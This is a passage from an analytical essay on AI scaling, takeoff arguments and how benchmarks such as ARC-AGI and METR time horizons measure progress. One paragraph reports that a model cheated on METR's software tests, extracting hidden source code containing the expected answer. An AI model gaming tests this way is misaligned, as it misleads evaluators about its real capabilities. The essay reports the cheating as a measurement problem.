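A critic can answer that puzzles have a maximum score, so any system that improves steadily will eventually reach it. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in the world, and says that Astra's result doesn't prove general intelligence. A high score may also reflect skill at one kind of puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, built around the structure of the grids and trained in a few hours on a single chip. It solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles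 in the first version of ARC-AGI but only about 17 per cent of those in the second.

The cost of each answer is better evidence for the critics. In late 2025, the top contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle, the best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20, and the best system built around a commercial model scored 54 per cent at about $30. Each tenfold increase in cost added roughly 13 or 14 percentage points, much as Felten would have predicted. Individual models also show diminishing returns, since their scores typically level off as they spend longer reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

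But these figures describe returns at one moment. On the late-2025 pattern, a score of 95 per cent would have cost around $25,000 per puzzle, and OpenAI probably paid far less than that nine months later, because newer models shifted the whole curve of score against price. The critics can correctly reply that developers spent heavily to train those models, but that means the price of an answer at any one time is a poor guide to what later systems can do.

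Progress on fixed hardware has been slower. ARC Prize's contest limits every entry to the same modest computers, and its 2025 winner scored 24 per cent. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reached 31.53 per cent in 2026 by combining that entry with a program that uses no neural network. Some of the large gap between this score and 95 per cent reflects the contest's other restrictions, but the gap supports the view that much of the progress came from greater resources.

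Chollet can also say that his theory allowed for all this. His 2012 essay predicted linear progress if resources grew exponentially, "or even better" if they grew fast enough. The ARC record is therefore compatible with his model, but the model is hard to refute, because he could attribute either fast or slow progress to how quickly resources grew relative to difficulty. Testing it would require a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the rate of progress.

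### Chollet's later position

Chollet has defended his view of scientific progress since 2012. A later note at the top of his essay cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as providing data to support it. His best-known criticism of recent AI concerns large language models instead. He called them a dead end on the way to general intelligence and said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, in a 2024 podcast quoted by Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

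The ARC results count against the stronger version of that remark, since OpenAI's own models went on to solve Chollet's puzzles. ARC Prize's September 2026 report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in capability. That is a marked change of tone about current AI. But neither the podcast remark nor the report withdraws his 2017 argument that bottlenecks will keep self-improvement from exploding, and that argument is consistent with everything in the report.

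### Which claims survive

The scaling record contradicts Walsh's claim about topping out, at least over the range that developers have tested. It also shows that systems can become strong even when each gain requires far more resources. Anyone who in 2017 took steeply diminishing returns as a reason to expect weak AI in the 2020s was wrong, and the size of the exponent was never a good reason to expect it.

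The scaling results do not refute Felten's claim that exponential inputs bring linear gains or Chollet's claim that steady progress requires growing resources. The ARC-AGI-2 prices lend Felten's claim some support. Naam's ceiling remains untested because it applies to AI systems that redesign themselves on a fixed budget, and developers' budgets have grown throughout.

Astra's results don't refute the claims about feedback either, for a similar reason. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games faster than most people, but those games don't get harder after earlier players find the easy solutions, and winning one doesn't produce a better player. ARC Prize is now considering how its next tests could measure recursive self-improvement.

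## How the choice of measure changes the size of the returns

If a chess program gains 400 Elo points every decade, its rating rises at a steady rate, but its odds of beating the original version grow exponentially, to ten to one after one decade and a hundred to one after two. Critics of fast takeoff and their opponents often disagree because they pick different scales for measuring progress, which looks slow on one and fast on the other.

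### Elo and its exponential

In the statistical model behind Elo ratings, every player has a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, the rating is just the logarithm of this strength, with constants that make the numbers match an older chess ranking:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + constant

The returns are much larger when measured by strength than by ratings. Thompson and colleagues found that ratings rise by 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which fits Felten's logarithmic pattern. Measured by strength, the same gain is a power law with an exponent of 242/400, or about 0.6, so doubling a program's strength takes only about three times the computing power.

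Readers objected along these lines as soon as Felten published his chess argument, and he answered them in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He agreed that a rating exponential in Elo, which he called "ExpElo", makes the same predictions as Elo, and that anyone can turn a linearly growing measure into an exponential one, or the reverse. He cared about which scale is the natural measure of skill. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into evenly spaced classes 200 points wide.

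That's a good reason to use Elo to rank people, but it has little to do with takeoff, which depends on how much further progress a more skilled designer produces. The federation didn't design its classes with that in mind. Sami Liedes, a commenter, argued that chess results only rank players, so any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly.

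Felten also expected growth in chess ratings to stop soon on either scale, since nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1 per cent of her moves and a game lasts 50 moves. She plays at least half her games without a mistake and scores at least 50 per cent in those, so she scores at least 25 per cent overall against a perfect opponent. Her rating is therefore at most about 200 points below that of perfect play, which research by Ken Regan suggested is around 3600. Felten put the best programs of the time at 3400 to 3500, and they had been gaining about 50 points a year. But this ceiling applies only to chess, and a program that reached it could still improve a lot at other things.

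Felten's model of takeoff is as sensitive to scale as his chess data. In that model, intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to its own logarithm, so it rises only a little faster than a straight line. Now measure the same system by J = e^I, as someone who preferred ExpElo might. Its growth becomes

dJ/dt = J × log(log J)

and J eventually outgrows every exponential, although nothing about the system has changed.

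*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that taking the logarithm of a measure does not change whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Felten's system never reaches infinity on either scale, so his model rules out this most extreme kind of explosion. A takeoff could still be very fast without one.

### Felten's error-rate model

Error rates look like a way out of this problem, because people can usually agree on what counts as a mistake. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten built a simple model of what lower error rates are worth. People's error rate at some task stays constant, while the AI's error rate falls exponentially and drops below the human rate at a date he calls t*. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, then each decision made with an error rate of e is worth on average

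V = R − (R − W)e

The AI's improvement adds no value before t*, because people are still doing the task. After t*, the AI takes over, and the value climbs quickly at first, then flattens out as it approaches R.

Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one nothing, people err 5 per cent of the time, and the AI's error rate halves every year, matching people's at t*. A year before t*, the AI errs 10 per cent of the time, so people do the work and each decision is worth 95 cents on average. A year after t*, the AI errs 2.5 per cent of the time, so it does the work and each decision is worth 97.5 cents. The AI can never add more than 5 cents per decision, and it adds half of that in the first year after t*.

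Felten, who argues that there won't be a singularity, observed that over a long period this curve looks like a single step, which he thought was a long way from an intelligence explosion. The model supports his thesis in that exponential improvement in accuracy produces only a bounded gain in value. But it also weakens his thesis, because the AI's error rate falls smoothly while its value stays at zero for years and then mostly arrives within a year or two. If many tasks crossed the human level at around the same time, a smooth technical trend would cause an abrupt economic change. One reader reasonably asked whether a step function isn't a kind of singularity.

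The step is small only because the model counts each decision separately. Felten allowed that doing one task better might improve the results of other tasks, which would multiply the gain. Suppose a job consists of 50 of these decisions, and a single wrong answer ruins it. At t*, with a 5 per cent error rate, about 8 per cent of jobs succeed. One, two and three years later, the figures are 28, 53 and 73 per cent. Over those three years, the value of each decision rises by about 5 per cent, while the value of each job rises more than ninefold.

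### Accuracy per step and length of task

If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The length of job that succeeds half the time is therefore

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Improvement on the row above | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 | 2 |
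| 99% | 9 points | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each improvement in accuracy is a tenth as large as the one before, but multiplies the length of the job a model can complete by about ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests made up of short questions make AI progress look slower than it is.

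They also ran an experiment in which length was the only difficulty. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan anything, so any failure was a mistake in carrying out a simple instruction.

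The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All except the smallest in each family were almost always right on the first turn. Even so, the best model's chance of having made no mistake fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink as models grew. Sinha and colleagues decided against fitting a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes.

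A model that stayed 99 per cent accurate would have lasted about 69 turns, so accuracy must have been falling along the way. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models handled a long record well if it was correct, but they still tended to follow wrong answers with more wrong answers. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this tendency.

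Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could add no more than six without reasoning, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that perform similarly on short questions can therefore differ widely on long ones. The task is narrow, and a spreadsheet could do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

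"Illusion" is still too strong a word. When accuracy is high, the formula is very close to n = 0.69/(1 − p), so the length of the job is inversely proportional to the error rate. Doubling the length means halving the errors, and the formula doesn't include how much compute that takes. If errors per step fell in the same way as the reducible loss, doubling the length would take about 49 times the compute, and the returns would be as poor as ever. Switching from accuracy to length removes the misleading ceiling at 100 per cent but doesn't reduce the compute needed for the same improvement.

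### METR's time horizons

Real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure it by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI agents. For each agent, they fitted a curve of its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, but the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter.

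Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50% horizon. Under this model, an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

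The model also predicts that horizons shorten as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. With horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would take nearly four years to reach the present 50% horizon.

Human testers did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 per cent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant failure rate would give 6.25 per cent at 12 hours. But 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half, so the correct figure is about 0.4 per cent, and the mismatch is much bigger than he thought. He suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

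Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for AI agents as well. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his newer view that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", and argues that these curves can't establish such a decline. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easy ones, so the average failure rate appears to fall with length even if it is constant within every task.

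Running the same task more than once helps separate these explanations because it shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. When Zhao applied this method to METR's original data, the results for the five leading models suggested that failure rates rise during a task, which fits what Sinha and colleagues saw in models that don't reason. But Zhao's finding depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and the result in METR's newer data varies with how METR obtained the human times. Until somebody settles this, the 50% horizon is a poor guide to the 99% horizon, which is the one that matters for work that nobody checks.

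### How far to trust the horizons

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) revised its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

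The newest time-horizon values are very uncertain. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the suite had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure, because METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the model's horizon as anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating. At the original doubling rate, that range covers more than two and a half years of progress.

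Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR chose tasks a program can score, that the tasks don't involve working with anyone else, and that very few of them punish mistakes. He also argues that the human times come from a small and biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. These objections count more against the level of the horizons than against their growth. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth would be misleading if AI agents improved faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones, and there is now some evidence on whether they do.

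METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations they designed useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

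Ramez Naam, who proposed a ceiling on self-improvement in a 2014 essay, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. Some of these data appear in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also differed widely by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models.

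These figures support Naam on how long the horizon is. They imply a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well below the leading benchmark results. They support him less on how fast it is growing. Under Ord's constant-rate model, both increases imply that the horizon almost doubled in seven months, which is the pace of METR's original trend. Fitting METR's own kind of curve to the same four numbers gives a doubling about every five months. That is slower than the benchmark's recent pace, so the gap would keep growing as Naam says, but the horizon would still grow exponentially.

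### An exponent for task length

Time horizons can go into the same kind of formula as loss. A doubling every 207 days is a 3.4-fold increase each year. On Epoch AI's estimates, effective compute was growing about 12-fold each year. If the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power a, then 12^a = 3.4, and

a = ln 3.4 / ln 12 ≈ 0.49

The exponent for the horizon is below 1, so returns still diminish, but far less steeply than for loss. Doubling the horizon takes about four times the effective compute, whereas halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

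The figure is only as reliable as the two growth rates used to calculate it. The table assumes that effective compute grows 12-fold a year and varies the doubling time for horizons. The middle doubling time, four months, comes from Newsroom America.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year | Exponent | Effective compute needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4-fold | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
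| 4 months | 8-fold | 0.84 | 2.3 times |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 1.14 | 1.8 times |

The exponent in the last row is above 1, which would mean increasing returns rather than diminishing ones. This result is unreliable because the 12-fold figure is an estimate of earlier growth in effective compute. After 2024, developers also expanded reinforcement learning from a very small base and let models reason for longer. If effective compute grew faster than 12-fold in those years, the exponent is too high.

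Better methods may have contributed more lately. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a METR investigation of Anthropic found the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

The efficiency part of the 12-fold figure is also uncertain. It assumes that methods that reduce the compute needed to predict text reduce the compute needed to complete tasks by the same factor. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the exponent for the original trend would be 0.59. If it grew fivefold each year, the exponent would be 0.41. The calculation also attributes every improvement in the horizon to effective compute, including improvements from better tools and the software around the model.

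The exponents for loss come from experiments, but this one comes from comparing two trends over the same years, which is its most serious weakness. Any two quantities that grow exponentially will give an exponent when compared this way. It fairly summarizes how the industry's inputs and results moved together, but a developer couldn't rely on it to predict the horizon of a model trained with four times the compute.

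If horizons were the inverse of the error rate per step, an exponent of 0.49 would mean that these errors had fallen much faster than the reducible loss, whose exponent is about 0.18. That's possible if, as Gwern argued, the mistakes that matter most barely affect the loss. Reinforcement learning could also contribute, because it trains models directly on finishing tasks. Agents may also have become better at noticing and undoing mistakes, which would lengthen horizons without making each step more accurate.

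### The price of a finished task

A developer's revenue is a poor measure of capability, even though dollars seem to avoid the problem of scale because a dollar is the same size everywhere on the axis. Revenue combines how many people use a model, how much they use it and what they pay. It can rise quickly without any gain in capability, as customers work out what a model is good for, and competition can hold it down while capability improves. Rapidly growing revenue can justify buying more compute even when each improvement in the model is very expensive, but it doesn't mean that the next improvement will be any easier to find.

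Usage inside OpenAI shows that spending and capability can grow at very different rates. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of AI reached $2,400 in October, 62 per cent more than in September, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had taken seven months to double. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. They evidently value the agents highly, but they don't pay for them themselves, so neither the $2,400 nor the 30 per cent is a market price.

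The price of a finished task is closer to what a takeoff would depend on. If a program can check the result, an agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and the expected price is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. Under Ord's constant failure rate, an agent with a one-hour horizon needs an average of 256 attempts to finish an eight-hour task. An agent with a two-hour horizon needs 16, one with a four-hour horizon needs 4, and one with an eight-hour horizon needs 2. At a fixed price per attempt, the first doubling of the horizon cuts the price of the finished task 16-fold and the last cuts it only twofold. Agents with short horizons are useless, however cheap they are, if a person has to check each attempt.

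The same progress can make prices seem to collapse or hardly change, depending on the task being priced. Epoch AI's estimate of rapidly falling costs covers things AI could already do, while Ord looked at the longer reasoning behind new abilities, so both can be right. The price of new abilities matters more for a takeoff, because AI systems would have to do research they can't do yet.

METR has also tried to price research directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI is cheaper, and above it the human is. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further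 1 per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, and called that figure very uncertain.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. METR estimates that people would have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Returns to research spending therefore diminished faster for AI than for people, at least on this one heavily optimised project and with these models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

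This kind of measurement has an advantage over the time horizon. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a system that completed METR's software tasks with perfect reliability would have an infinite time horizon but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. The time horizon is also a duration, whereas a takeoff depends on how fast each round of improvement goes.

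Researchers could test the measures against each other by recording each new model's loss, time horizon, price per finished task and expenditure horizon, then giving the models to similar research teams and timing how long each team takes to reach the same gain in algorithmic efficiency. The best measure for judging takeoff would be the one whose values for earlier models best predicted how much later models speed up research, including on projects not used to design the measure. If each doubling of the time horizon kept cutting research time by the same proportion, the time horizon's mild exponent would be strong evidence against the critics' view. The critics could fairly say that their opponents had picked the wrong scale if horizons kept doubling but research hardly got faster.

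## How spending and better algorithms kept progress fast

On the estimates that Ord cites in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, with physical compute up fourfold and efficiency up threefold. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, one year of this multiplies the total loss by

12^(−0.050) ≈ 0.88

which is a fall of about 12 per cent. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154, one year multiplies the reducible loss by 12^(−0.154), or about 0.68, which is a fall of about 32 per cent. (The refitted Chinchilla constants make it 36 per cent.)

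At 32 per cent a year, the reducible loss halves every 22 months, even though each halving takes about 91 times the effective compute.

### Money, chips and people

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the growth in physical compute to two trends. The compute that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Multiplied together, these make physical compute grow 3.75-fold a year, close to Ord's figure of four. Better algorithms add a threefold gain in efficiency, which brings the total to 11.25-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, better algorithms supplied 45 per cent of this growth, extra spending 38 per cent and cheaper hardware 17 per cent. Naam's calculation held the budget fixed, so it left out the extra spending, which contributed more than twice as much as cheaper hardware.

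More recent figures are slightly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that efficiency improves twofold to sixfold a year. Effective compute would then grow 10-fold to 30-fold a year, and the reducible loss would fall by 30 to 41 per cent a year. Because the exponent is small, the threefold range in the efficiency estimate changes the yearly fall by only 11 percentage points.

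Better methods also cost money. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and that headcount across AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Headcount is a rough measure of research effort, since these companies also hired many people who do no research. But even the progress that needed no extra chips depended on a workforce that more than doubled every year.

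In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute much more of the progress to compute. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The best models' training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

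The 5,000-fold rise in compute is far too large to describe the industry as a whole, since growth of fivefold a year comes to about 56-fold in two and a half years. The starting point in the data is probably too low, because the best model listed for the first year is Meta's Llama 2 70B, and OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a stronger model. The midpoints of the first and last periods in the analysis are about 20 months apart. Over that time, fivefold annual growth would have raised compute about 14-fold, compared with the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, so their contributions would be much more equal. That split is also closer to an estimate Tadepalli uses, which attributes 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizon to better algorithms.

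Mertens and colleagues are more convincing on how much efficiency varies between models at any one time. Even after they controlled for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. A single yearly rate of improvement therefore summarizes very scattered data.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and track how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach it falls. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, according to *On the Origin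 of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

A serious weakness of the 2024 estimate, usually quoted as threefold a year, is that developers increased compute and improved their methods over the same years, so it's hard to tell from the models' results which of the two lowered the loss. The analysis also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the estimate, reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and accepts that this might be devastating.

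Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced the problem by using families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. They first combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Within each family, they then measured how a model's score, S, rose with its training compute, F:

S = k ln F + b

The slope k is the return to compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models from any developer, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

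This result is fragile because the slope k is small and sits in the denominator of an exponent. The yearly gain is fourfold with the slope from Llama 2 and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, it ranges from no gain to fiftyfold. The term b includes everything that training compute doesn't explain, including better data and longer reasoning at run time.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, because it measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone has demonstrated it. For each level of a combined benchmark score, it tracks the least training compute used by any model to reach that level. The median improvement was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. But the estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which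 shows how much they depend on a few models. In an extreme example of this problem from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 244-million-fold.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark-scale paper, objected that the high numbers came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the post's author removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that he had been wrong, but still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. He agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. His own forecast implied that the compute required to reach one benchmark level would fall about 13-fold over the following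 year.

Catch-up rates matter for how widely AI capabilities spread, but they are much less informative about takeoff. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation reproduces existing capabilities with less compute, but somebody has to train the larger model first, and a takeoff requires capabilities that no model yet has.

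### Better data or better algorithms

Epoch AI's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that efficiency rises tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. It finds this figure suspicious because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's developers were about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different.

Better data is one explanation. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models with combinations of training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

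Multiplying those two gains gives 44-fold, but the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they removed several improvements from a small transformer. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, while the combined gain was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains reported for individual techniques therefore probably overestimates progress.

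Patel and Han caution that small models may benefit more from carefully chosen text, because they have little capacity to waste. They also point out that better recipes made much larger training runs possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that work on algorithms was unimportant.

The table compares the yearly estimates. The figures for Hernandez and Brown and for Mertens and colleagues come from spreading the total gain over the period.

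| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, methods shared by developers | about 3.5-fold |
| MIRI | Cost of catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |
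| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data | 1.57-fold |

Much of the disagreement arises because these are different quantities. Tadepalli needed another one, the compute required to run a model at a fixed level of performance. That determines how many AI workers a given stock of chips can support. An estimate based on the prices of open models implies an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold a year, and combining it with three estimates from training lowers the figure to 2.5-fold.

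### Constant or exponent

Ord claimed that better algorithms lower the constant in the scaling law but leave the exponent unchanged. On a chart with logarithmic axes, this would shift the line without changing its slope, so each improvement would reduce the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained both at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so the lines had different slopes.

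The transformer's exponent was 0.093, which, combined with the two gaps, implies an exponent of about 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 1,700 times the compute for the transformer and about 30,000 times for the LSTM. Both figures are far above the factor of 91 from Hoffmann, but the text and the tokens were different. In 2017 the Baidu team had found no design that changed an exponent, so the transformer's larger exponent is the first clear exception among the experiments on text discussed here.

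Most later improvements fit Ord's description. Gundlach and colleagues also built a transformer without several refinements introduced since 2017, and its exponent was almost identical to the modern version's. The Chinchilla advice on balancing parameters and data is an intermediate case, because it saves more compute in larger runs without changing the exponent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that the transformer was worth 10 to 50 times the compute at large scale, while multi-query attention, a later refinement, saved almost no training compute. In reinforcement learning, Khatri's experiments had already shown that a better training recipe can change the slope.

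Ord was describing the routine yearly refinements to language models, and he is mostly right about those. He is wrong if he meant that algorithms can't improve the exponent, because the transformer did improve it. But even the better exponent is very small, so returns are still poor.

Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. Developers could get most of the gain without further inventions by training larger transformers, because the saving relative to an LSTM of the same quality grows with scale.

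Whether there appears to be any progress at all can depend on which model is used for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models are transformers that use only part of the network for each token, which makes them roughly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. If developers trained ever-larger models of this type without inventing anything new, their efficiency would appear to grow by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

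If this is right, multiplying compute growth by efficiency growth wrongly treats them as independent. Some of the threefold yearly efficiency gain would disappear if compute stopped growing, and an AI doing research on a fixed stock of chips would have to invent something new to recover that part, because extending the historical trend wouldn't provide it.

The evidence for this is still thin. The extrapolation goes from tiny models to training runs about a hundred thousand times larger, and researchers have spent much more effort learning to train transformers well than learning to train LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25 per cent either way, the two large changes still supplied most of the gain. This suggests that small errors in the slopes would not change the conclusion, but the lines could also bend in the untested range.

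### A forecast from budgets alone

In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected how often AI-generated programs would pass their tests as developers spent more on computing.

| Computing budget | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% |
| $100 million | about 75% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 90% |

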